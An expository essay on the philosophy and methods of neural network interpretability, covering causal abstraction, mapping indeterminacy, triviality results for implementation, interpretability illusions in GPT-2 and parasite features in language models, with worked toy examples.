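People who disagree about which variables a system has may use the same words for different changes, and may then see different outputs, unlike people who disagree only about whether to read a gate as AND or OR.

### One circuit with two sets of variables

The XNOR circuit for the task with two pairs has an inner variable for each pair, B₁ and B₂, and outputs yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The second circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard, M*, gives the same outputs but has different inner variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is 1 if the first pair match and 0 otherwise. D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, with 1 for yes. The output C copies D₂, and D₁ has no effect on it.

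Suppose M* receives two diamonds and two smiling faces, so that D₁, D₂ and C are all 1 and the answer is yes. If we overwrite D₁ with 0, D₂ stays at 1 and the answer is still yes, so the counterfactual "Had D₁ been 0, M* would have answered no" is false.

But we can also re-describe M* with these variables:

B₁ = D₁

B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, and 0 otherwise

This loses no information, because anyone who knows B₁ and B₂ can work out D₁ and D₂. In the new variables, M* is exactly the XNOR circuit. Setting B₁ to 0 while B₂ stays at 1 makes them unequal and changes the answer to no, so the counterfactual "Had B₁ been 0, M* would have answered no" is true.

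This is possible even though B₁ and D₁ always have the same value, because setting each one holds a different variable fixed. Setting D₁ leaves D₂ unchanged, while setting B₁ leaves B₂ unchanged, which requires D₂ to change along with D₁. Everyday counterfactuals can also depend on what is held fixed. If a room of 10 by 10 metres had been 12 metres wide and its length had stayed the same, its floor would have grown from 100 to 120 square metres. If the total length of its walls had stayed the same instead, the room would have been 12 by 8 metres, and its floor would have shrunk to 96 square metres.

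The table shows what each change does to M* when both pairs match.

| Operation on M* | D₁ | D₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Set D₁ to 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Set D₁ to 0 and give D₂ a new rule: 1 if the second pair differ, 0 if they match | 0 | 0 | no |

The last row describes the effect of setting B₁ to 0 only incompletely, because the new rule also depends on earlier interventions. If someone has already set B₂ to 1, D₂ no longer responds to the faces, and setting B₁ to 0 must make D₂ 0. Geiger, Harding and Icard need this dependence so that two interventions have the same effect in either order.

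Mapping indeterminacy can therefore change whether an explanation is true. The counterfactual "Had M* not registered that the first pair match, it would have answered no" is false if it refers to D₁ and true if it refers to B₁. We can't choose between D₁ and B₁ by asking which one means "the first pair match", because each is 1 exactly when the first pair match.

Each result in the table is fixed once we specify which values and rules to replace and what to replace them with. Only the short sentence is indeterminate, because it doesn't specify which operation to carry out.

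Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge the intuition that setting B₁ is a trick, in which the experimenter rewires D₂ to produce the desired effect. They also point out that M* has an unusual vehicle for the content "the two shapes are the same". We have to identify this vehicle by the operation that makes the circuit represent sameness, because a set of states is not enough to pick it out.

### Rocks and walls

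Loose standards for re-description lead to absurd results. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple program that moves between a limited number of states. For example, a program might spend one minute in state 0, the next in state 1 and a third back in state 0. A rock is never in the same physical condition twice, because its temperature and other properties keep changing. If we label its conditions in the first and third minutes "0" and its conditions in the second minute "1", the rock has run the program.

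In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle similarly claimed that, under a suitable mapping, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. A triviality result is a proof that nearly every system implements nearly every computation under a given definition of implementation. It shows that the definition is too weak for us to learn anything about a particular system by applying it.

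David Chalmers replied in a 1996 paper that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did, whereas a program also determines what would have happened from other states. He found that requiring the mapping to cover those other states was not enough, because a system with little more than a clock and a dial could still meet the requirement. He therefore also required the program's state to have several components. Each must correspond to a separate part of the system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do.

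Geiger, Harding and Icard regard causal abstraction as a more exact version of this idea. It requires interventions on each part to have matching results, a requirement that no mapping for the rock is designed to meet. But causal abstraction doesn't rule out triviality if we allow every possible translation.

### Every algorithm in every network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a network implements every algorithm for the task it performs, if any reversible re-description of each layer is permitted. Their theorem covers interventions that copy in values from other runs, including runs that themselves contain interventions. It rests on five assumptions:

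- We could number all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each inner variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
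- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost certainly for language models with random initial weights, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail in principle when a model has a very large vocabulary, but they cite evidence that it rarely does.

We can see how the proof works in the small network that outputs true only if both its inputs are true. One strange algorithm for this task first computes a variable V, which is 1 if the two inputs are equal, and then outputs true if V and the first input, x₁, are both 1. This gives the right answer for all four input pairs, but nothing in the network's weights suggests that the network compares its inputs.

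To make the algorithm fit, we re-describe the middle layer with two new variables, u and w. We number the inputs from 1 to 4, and both variables take the input's number as their value.

| Input | h₁, h₂ | u, w | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −0.34, 0.94 | 2, 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.94, 0.34 | 3, 3 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.60, 1.28 | 4, 4 | 1 |

We then match u to V, counting V as 1 when u is 1 or 4. Suppose we run the network on (1, 0) but replace u with its value from (0, 0). This gives u = 1 and w = 3. No input produces this combination, so we can choose which activations it stands for. With V = 1 and x₁ = 1, the algorithm outputs true, so we let the combination stand for h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, which give a network output of 0.2 and therefore also the answer true.

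The algorithm requires true for three of the twelve mixed combinations like this and false for the other nine. Infinitely many pairs of activations lead to each answer, so we can give every combination its own pair. All 16 interchange interventions then succeed, and the IIA is 100%.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. If we can number the inputs, we can also number the states that inputs and interventions produce. But the activations have too many possible settings to number, so an unused setting is always available for another mixed state. A further step pairs off the remaining activations to make the whole map reversible.

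The map in this example contains a table of the algorithm's answers. The counterfactual "Had V been 1 on the input (1, 0), the network would have answered true" is true relative to the map, but only because setting h₁ and h₂ to 1 makes the output positive. The same method would have worked for any other algorithm that gives the same answers on ordinary inputs, so its success doesn't show how this network gets its answers.

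### What a search can find

A theorem that a suitable map exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues repeated the search for the three algorithms on networks trained for the task with two pairs. In one version they replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network, which can bend and stretch the space of activations in ways that can be undone.

With rotations, the algorithms with a variable for one pair or for both pairs fitted much worse in the third layer, as in earlier work. With the more flexible maps, the same algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer. Researchers had used the pattern found with rotations to locate the comparison of the pairs in the first layer. That conclusion therefore depends on the type of map.

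For the algorithm that compares both pairs, the most flexible map also reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer of networks with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they can't do the task. Plausibly, the map itself performed part of the computation, since the search adjusted it to make interventions give the algorithm's answers.

For the third algorithm, which has a variable for the identity of the first object, IIA stayed at about 50%, or chance level, whichever type of map the search used. Based on further experiments, Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small to find a better map, since the layers of the network under study still seem to carry the object's identity. If so, the score is low because the search failed, and it doesn't show that the network under study lacks the variable.

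They then tested language models from the Pythia family on indirect object identification. In this task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then describes Kristi giving something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet with a flexible map, the algorithm fit models of all four sizes almost perfectly when their weights were still random.

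The largest model began to improve at the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map gave a nearly perfect fit throughout training, even before the model had learned anything, while rotations approached a perfect fit only by the end. The flexible map's score alone therefore couldn't show whether a model solves the task.

### Many fits without elaborate maps

Several explanations can fit a network even when we use its neurons as the variables. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check all its possible circuits.

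Even a function as simple as XOR can be computed by several algorithms. One computes whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if the first condition holds and the second doesn't. Another computes "a but not b" and "b but not a", and outputs 1 if either holds. On the input a = 1, b = 0, setting the variable for "both" to 1 changes the first algorithm's output to 0. Setting the variable for "b but not a" to 1 leaves the second algorithm's output at 1. If both algorithms fit a network, both counterfactuals are true of it, but they concern different variables.

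Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies. In one, they looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They then labelled the neurons in each part as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels per part, or about 45,500 in all. In the other strategy, they started with two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's inner variables under interchange interventions. After discarding any mapping contained in another, they had 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including at least one for each algorithm.

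The 159 mappings are the stronger evidence for mapping indeterminacy because they passed intervention tests. The labels in the first strategy only had to agree with the values that neurons took on ordinary inputs. The circuits also show what a part of the network can do alone, which may differ from what it does within the whole network.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. That is too strict for counterfactual explanations. If changing either of two groups of neurons has the predicted effect, both counterfactual claims are true, just as two switches can each turn off the same light. The explanations conflict only if someone claims that one group is the only place where the network computes the variable.

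Larger networks allowed more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit interpretation counts are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

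Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of rival explanations, though adding more than four gates made no further significant difference. This gives some reason to hope that models trained on many tasks have fewer rival explanations. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run a complete search on a large language model, so we don't know how far the problem extends to such models.

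### Linear maps only

An obvious reply is to permit only linear maps, such as rotations. This excludes the strange algorithm for the small network. On the input (1, 0), the network's output is −0.52. Under the algorithm, copying in V from (0, 0) must make the answer true, so it must raise the output by more than 0.52. Copying in V from (1, 1) must do the same. The change from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is the sum of the changes from (1, 0) to (0, 0) and from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and under a linear map the effects of these changes add up. Copying in V from (0, 1) would therefore raise the output by more than 1.04 and make the answer true. But the algorithm requires false, because the inputs in (0, 1) are unequal.

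The restriction also excludes the re-description of M*. In ordinary arithmetic, B₂ = 1 − D₁ − D₂ + 2D₁D₂, which is non-linear because of the term 2D₁D₂.

Linear maps are a reasonable choice because a unit adds up weighted activations, so it can easily use a variable that lies along one direction, but not one that only a complicated formula can recover. Neuroscientists give a similar reason for using linear methods to read information from brain activity. But Geiger, Harding and Icard report that some of their colleagues find linear maps too permissive and others find them unnecessarily restrictive.

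A network could store a variable non-linearly, and the restriction would then hide it. It isn't clear what counts as non-linear storage. Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this work as evidence against the linear view, whereas Geiger, Harding and Icard describe it as showing linear features with more than one dimension.

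Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss part of what the network does, but unrestricted maps can fit anything. They lean towards the linear view because, in their experiments, the scores for rotations rose along with the model's performance during training, but they admit that they can't turn this impression into a formal argument. In some cases the rotations' scores also exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may have learned part of the task.

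Intermediate limits are possible, but researchers have to decide how much complexity to allow. The same dispute arose over probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property instead of finding it in the activations. Some researchers proposed measuring how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others proposed weighing its accuracy against its complexity. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never resolved.

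Linear maps don't guarantee a single explanation either. The 159 mappings for the XOR network used no translation, so a rule that permits only linear maps still allows all of them. Searching with linear maps can also identify directions that control the output even though the network doesn't normally use them. The next section discusses this problem.

### A low bar for implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to accept the triviality result. They are inclined to say that a system implements an algorithm whenever some translation makes the two match, which would mean that M* implements the XNOR circuit. But they deny that every true claim about implementation is a good explanation.

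Their main reason is that each intervention has the effect the algorithm predicts, and a researcher can change one variable while leaving the others as they were. On a purely interventionist view, it is hard to see what else an explanation would need. They compare Sutter and colleagues' theorem with older results about control, such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that a good regulator of a system must be a model of it. On this reading, Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows how to control a network through any algorithm we like.

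In the small network, however, the recipe required us to look up the algorithm's answer for each mixed state and then choose activations that produce it. This gives us real control, but the algorithm adds nothing to it, because anyone who can do this could set the activations directly without using V.

This reply keeps the counterfactuals true but makes some of them uninformative. If every algorithm for the task fits, learning that a particular one fits doesn't help us understand the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore also expect a good explanation to be simple enough for people to use, and to help them predict what the system will do on new inputs and after further training.

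### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

The table for the small network covers all four of its inputs. Most networks have far more inputs than anyone could list, and a map that works like a table gives no guidance about inputs missing from it. Nicholas Shea argued in 2007 that we should attribute representations to a system only if they help explain how it handles new cases.

Sutter and colleagues' experiment with names supports this idea. The flexible map had low IIA on sentences containing names that had not occurred in the search. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps to find causal variables in language models. The variables helped predict the models' behaviour on altered versions of a task, including cases where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, a model answered correctly if it had matched the new input to an algorithm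 it already used.

This is the best reply because it explains what is wrong with the trivial maps, which describe the cases we already know but fail on others. The test also doesn't require us to assign meanings to internal states, since it only compares the algorithm's predictions with the network's outputs. We may still use meaning to choose new inputs, as when we decide that sentences with unfamiliar names belong to the same task.

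It is less clear how new the inputs must be. The flexible maps worked on new sentences when the names were familiar, so they would have passed an easier test. Two explanations may also generalise equally well. M* and the XNOR circuit agree on every input, so no new input can separate them.

Further training might distinguish the two circuits. Suppose we attach a new output unit to the inner variables and train only its weights, so that it reports whether the second pair match. The unit compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. In the XNOR circuit, it can copy B₂. In M*, it would have to test whether D₁ and D₂ are equal, which no single unit of this kind can do. The circuits therefore differ in what they make easy to learn, which gives us a reason to prefer D₁ and D₂ as the variables of M* without considering what either means.

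### Living with several explanations

We might instead stop expecting a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss this option and compare it with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but predict the same motions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

Scientists often accept several explanations of the same phenomenon because they answer different questions or describe different levels of detail. But the explanations of the XOR network all answer the same question at the same level. They also differ in more than wording, since some place a variable in neurons that others ignore.

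This need not matter for a particular counterfactual. A researcher who specifies which activations to change, and how, makes a claim that is true or false whatever other mappings exist. The researcher can also check whether the claim holds under every mapping that passes the chosen tests, as we did with rival meanings for the gate. We may, however, have to give up the claim to have found the algorithm that the network uses. Preferring simpler explanations might narrow the choice, but Méloux and colleagues found that it couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is enough reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

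### Letting content choose the map

Some philosophers, including Shagrir, Sprevak and Rescorla, would use content to narrow down which computations a system counts as performing. For networks, this would mean that an acceptable map must respect what the states represent. The strange algorithm would then be ruled out, because nothing in the small network represents whether its inputs are equal. If this worked, counterfactual explanations would need semantic content, since content would help determine which variables they are about.

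The difficulty is that many theories derive content from causal role:

1. A state's content depends on its causes and effects within the system.
2. Which causes and effects it has depends on how we divide the system into variables.
3. According to the proposal, content tells us how to divide the system into variables.

This is circular, because we need the variables to find the contents that are supposed to help us find the variables. In M*, for example, we can attribute the content "the two faces show the same expression" to B₂, but B₂ is available only if we have already accepted the re-description that we were supposed to use content to judge.

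Criteria that mention information don't remove the circularity. D₁ and B₁ carry the same information, since they are always equal. In the small network, u identifies the input completely, so it carries information about whether the inputs are equal. Interventions on u also change the answer in the way the algorithm predicts, which suggests that the network uses this information. And u could misrepresent the input, because we can set it to 1 when the inputs are unequal. So u seems to satisfy all three of Harding's criteria for representation, although we invented it to make a point. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that loose standards for implementation may lead to too many claims about representation, and the claim that u represents whether the inputs are equal is an example.

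A defender of content can't rule out the trivial map just by choosing the variables and their contents together, because the trivial map and its contents also form a consistent pair. Ruling it out takes a further standard, such as simplicity or success on new inputs. But we could use that standard to choose between maps without mentioning content.

The circularity disappears if content comes from something other than causal role. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention this possibility, but point out that it goes beyond a purely interventionist account of explanation. A natural candidate is the training history, which Dretske's argument relies on. The history would still have to favour one division into variables over the others, but D₁ and B₁ would have indicated the same thing throughout training.

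### Stating the assumptions

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed related to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem in a more serious form, because many methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests removes some of these results, but it doesn't help if several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations could determine it uniquely, and on this view many explanations of networks are not.

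The paper proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model that someone fits to a network for a stated purpose. The researcher should state in advance which questions the model must answer, how much each question counts, which kinds of model are allowed, and how to measure errors. The researcher should then report the uncertainty and compare the result with what the same method finds in a network with random weights.

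The original experiment on the task with two pairs fits this scheme fairly well. The questions were interchange interventions on the pairs, the admissible models were three algorithms mapped to the network by rotations, and the measure was interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Geiger, Wu and colleagues also made the comparison with random networks. "This network implements the circuit" is short for a longer claim that includes these conditions, and that claim remains true even though a more flexible map would make other algorithms fit.

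*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of rival explanations. Sometimes many models fit the same observations, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of model. In other cases, such as backup heads in language models, the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, and the remedy is more targeted interventions.

More interventions will not always settle which variables to use. Even if the table listed every possible operation on M*, people who prefer B₁ and people who prefer D₁ would agree on every row. A rule about which maps are admissible can decide between them. If only rotations are allowed, the re-description that introduces B₂ is ruled out, and it is true that M* would still have answered yes if it had not registered that the first pair match. Anyone who makes that claim should state the rule with it.

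## Interventions that control the output through states the model does not use

Allowing only linear maps avoids Sutter and colleagues' triviality result, but a linear map can still combine two directions that are unrelated in the network's own computation. Activations along the first vary with the input but don't affect the answer. Changing the activation along the second would change the answer, but that activation normally stays the same across inputs. Intervening on the combined direction then changes the output as predicted, even though the network normally computes its answer another way.

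### A network with three units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies a number x:

h₁ = x  h₂ = 0  h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and only h₃ carries x from the input to the output. The unit h₁ is disconnected, because it varies with the input but no weight connects it to the output. The unit h₂ is dormant, because it could change the output but is 0 on every input.

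Suppose the input is 1 and we copy in values from a run on the input 5. Copying h₃ changes the output to 5, while copying h₁ or h₂ changes nothing. Now we re-describe the first two units by their sum and difference:

a = h₁ + h₂  d = h₁ − h₂

Both a and d are 1 on the input 1 and 5 on the input 5. If we set a to 5 and leave d at 1, h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Copying a therefore works exactly as well as copying h₃ for every pair of inputs. Yet h₃ stayed at 1 throughout. The difference between the two inputs came from h₁. Because a mixes h₁ with h₂, copying a put half of that difference into h₂, where its effect on the output is doubled.

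### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They looked for it in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, a task in which the giver's name occurs twice and the model has to supply the other name. Earlier research had found attention heads that signal whether the repeated name came first or second. These heads add the signal to the residual stream, the running total of every layer's output, and later heads use it. An MLP layer between the two sets of heads seemed to contribute almost nothing. This layer maps its 3,072 activations to only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the output.

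Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in this layer and, for comparison, one in the residual stream. They then copied values between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead over the other name was lost, and how often the answer changed.

| What they copied | Lead lost | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
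| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Copying the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. If the layer contributed a signal about the order of the names, copying it should have transferred that signal instead. The direction in the residual stream did behave like a variable the model uses.

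They found a similar pattern with facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, copying along one direction in an MLP layer could change the model's output for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, but copying the whole layer had almost no effect. Such interventions are closely related to a popular method that edits facts by changing a layer's weights. This would explain an earlier finding that the method works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

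### A dispute about the word "illusion"

These results could also mean that the MLP layer contains two states that both reflect the order of the names and whose effects normally cancel. In the three-unit network, the output can be written as a − d + h₃, where a and d are always equal. Changing a alone would then expose an influence that the cancellation had hidden.

Makelov and colleagues think this possibility is unlikely. They argue that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model should contain such a direction, and that it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

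Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as reflecting how networks store information. They first object to the test that removes the disconnected part. The three-unit network's output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so even the direction of h₃ has a disconnected part. They calculate that without this part, copying from the input 5 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would fail the test, although it is the one unit that everybody accepts.

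Their calculation shortens the remaining direction. If we restore its length, as Makelov and colleagues' method requires, the output is 5 again, contrary to what Wu and colleagues expect. But the output is also 5 for a, because removing the disconnected part leaves the same direction in both cases. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot distinguish a from h₃ in this network.

A different set of variables shows why this is so hard:

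a = h₁ + h₂  b = h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃  c = −h₁ + h₂ + h₃

On every input, a is x, b is 3x and c is 0, and the output equals a + c. Now a carries the number, b is disconnected because it does not affect the output, and c is dormant because it can affect the output but is 0 on every input. The unit h₃ equals a third of b + c, so it is now the suspicious mixture of a disconnected part and a dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their small network, but reply that a language model has real parts, because attention heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work. They argue that a description that made their MLP direction look genuine would have to mix activations from different parts. This is a good reply. Copying a whole layer has the same result whichever variables we use to describe the activations within it, so the −8% doesn't depend on that choice.

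Wu and colleagues also object that the intervention failed to find anything, because it changes at most 4.2% of answers when GPT-2 gets 91.6% of them right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model contribute to the same signal, so a shift of nearly half the lead is large for one part. The objection has less force against the experiment on facts, where the intervention did change answers. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

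### States that no input produces

Copying a put the three-unit network in the state (3, 2, 1), which no input produces. But copying h₃ also put it in a state no input produces, (1, 0, 5), so an unnatural state alone is not enough to discredit an intervention.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that states the model does not naturally produce are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. Grant and colleagues prove that copying the values of single units from one natural state to another will eventually produce a state outside the natural region, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.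 They also tested three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, and each produced states measurably different from the natural ones.

They call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the claim under test, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour that the test doesn't measure. If the three units are the network's parts, (1, 0, 5) is harmless for a claim about the output, because only h₁ is mismatched and it affects nothing. In (3, 2, 1), the whole change comes from h₂, a unit that is otherwise always 0. This seriously undermines the claim that the network normally gets its answer through a, though not the claim that a can control the output.

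As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the states produced by interventions closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the departures from natural states without making the interventions less accurate. Such a penalty gives less protection when an intervention produces a state that the model does enter, but only on other inputs.

### Parasite features

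*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case in which neither direction needs to be dormant. An ordinary English language model has one added neuron, which is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so adding it does not change the model's behaviour. The model also has a direction that it constantly uses to choose between singular and plural verbs.

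Let g be the gender neuron and n the state along the number direction, and suppose that the model continues with "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives g = −1 and n = −1, while "The woman next to the counter" gives g = 1 and n = −1. A reversible linear map turns these into

p = g  q = n − g

For the man, p is −1 and q is 0. If we copy in p = 1 from the woman and leave q unchanged, n = p + q becomes 1 and the model continues with "are". The map has carried a difference in gender over to the number direction, which makes the model appear to give feminine subjects plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

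A rotation would do less here, because it can't amplify the difference. If we copy g + n and leave g − n alone, n rises only from −1 to 0. But if the gender neuron took the values −3 and 3, n would rise to 2, so a restriction to rotations is no guarantee. Sutter and colleagues prove one theorem for linear maps and another, with stricter conditions, for rotations. For linear maps there are three conditions:

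- A steering direction exists. The output takes one form when the state lies more than a distance s to one side along this direction, and the other form when it lies more than s to the other side.
- A discriminative direction exists. Two classes of inputs lie on opposite sides along it, each more than a distance t from the middle.
- The two directions are not parallel, and gap / spread > (max + s) / 2t.

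Here, gap is the smallest distance between an ordinary state and a steering threshold, and max is the largest distance of an ordinary state from the middle along the steering direction. The spread is the largest difference between states in one class along the discriminative direction.

The inequality comes from two requirements on the map, which multiplies a difference along the discriminative direction by a factor k and adds the result along the steering direction. Copying from the other class must always change the output, which requires 2tk > max + s. Copying from the same class must never change it, which requires k × spread < gap. If s is 0.5, t is 1, the spread is 0.2 and all ordinary states lie at −1 or 1 along the steering direction, any k between 0.75 and 2.5 meets both requirements. None of the conditions requires the network to connect the two directions.

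The proof also assumes that the network's ordinary answers agree with the algorithm's. In the gender example they don't. The model writes "is" after "the woman" where the algorithm requires "are", so one ordinary run is enough to reject that algorithm. Parasite features are more dangerous when the algorithm gives the right answers.

### Verbs and sums

Sutter and colleagues tested both kinds of case, using a map that rotates the activations and then applies a linear map to two of the resulting dimensions. In Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, they made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Qwen2-1.5b, the same intervention at the best layer raised the odds of the predicted verb form by a factor of about 17, compared with 8 for a rotation alone. In GPT2-medium, the factor was about 12 for both methods.

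They then moved Pythia-1b's state across the two dimensions and recorded the output. Masculine and feminine subjects differed along one diagonal, while the verb changed from singular to plural along the other. When they repeated this for real subject-verb agreement, singular subjects already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produced plural verbs.

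The second task is more realistic than one in which English verbs agree with gender, because its algorithm was suggested in a published benchmark for interpretability methods. Llama3.1-8b adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. The algorithm has a variable that is 1 when the last digits add up to more than 9, so it is 1 for 27 + 64 = 91 and 0 for 18 + 11 = 29. Copying its value from the second sum into the first should remove the carried ten and give 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in the model, but the slightly more flexible map found a state in layer 20 that passed this test on new sums.

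Two further experiments suggest that the model does not use this state. Sutter and colleagues retrained the map so that the same difference between sums would change the answer by a different amount, from 1 to 9. With an amount of 7, for example, the answer to 27 + 64 should become 84. No sensible method of addition carries a 7, but the intervention worked at least 96.6% of the time for every amount.

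They also removed the two dimensions. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 produce a carry, so if the removal had stopped Llama from carrying, it would have got nearly half of the sums wrong. Llama might still store a carry variable in a way that linear maps cannot detect.

### Control and dependence

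The experiment on sums separates two counterfactuals that are easy to confuse. "Had we set this state to its value from 18 + 11, the model would have answered 81" is a claim about control, and copying the state supports it. "Had this state not been there, the model would not have answered 91" is a claim about dependence. Copying alone can't establish this second claim, because the model might not have used the state to answer 91. Establishing it also requires removing the state, and here removal indicates that the claim is false for nearly every sum.

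Removal can mislead too, as the three-unit network shows.

| Operation on the input 1 | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Copy h₃ from the input 5 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Copy a from the input 5, leaving d | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| Set h₃ to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Set a to 0, leaving d | 0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0 |
| Set h₁ and h₂ to 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

Setting a to 0 changes the output the same way copying it did, by pushing h₂ away from 0. Removing a mixed direction is therefore another intervention through the dormant unit. The output stays the same only when we remove both directions that make up the mixture, as Sutter and colleagues did with their two dimensions.

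Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use a state. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for a missing component, so a small fall in accuracy after removing the state is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model didn't use it. A researcher could look for this self-repair by comparing the later components' activations with and without the removal. That comparison would miss a second copy of the carry elsewhere in layer 20, which could do the same job without changing any later component's activations.

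### Whether the diagnosis needs content

A feature is parasitic only if its two directions operate independently in the model. Sutter and colleagues admit that this independence is hard to define, but they offer two conditions they consider sufficient in general. The first is that the directions concern conceptually distinct features with no causal relation in the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second is that the directions don't interact in the computation, so moving the state along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the steering direction changes the output.

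The condition about distinct concepts involves meaning. We could replace part of it with statistics by sorting texts into two lists and checking whether plural verbs are equally common in both. But the condition describes what a competent model should do, and a model may do something else. Suppose we connect the gender neuron to the number direction, so that the model writes "are" after "the woman". Gender and number are as distinct as before, yet the feature is now genuine, and removing the neuron brings back "is". The meanings are the same in both models, but the feature is parasitic in only one, so meaning can't determine whether a feature is parasitic.

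This condition also doesn't help with the sums, where the carry and the tens digit are obviously related. The evidence for a parasite there is the layout of the two dimensions, the carried sevens and the removal, and we could report all of it with numbered states and lists of tokens.

The interaction condition is causal, and it handles the gender neuron easily. A neuron without outgoing weights can't interact with anything, whatever we call the neuron or the two kinds of sentence. But the condition is not enough by itself. In the three-unit network, h₁ and h₂ don't interact, but neither do b and c. The parasite would be a under one description and h₃ under the other, so we first need a rule for what counts as a part of the network. As with D₁ and B₁, we can't base this rule on meaning, because a and h₃ are equal on every input.

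Compensation can also hide an interaction. Sutter and colleagues add that two directions may influence each other while the model offsets that influence in normal operation, so finding an interaction doesn't prove that the model uses the connection.

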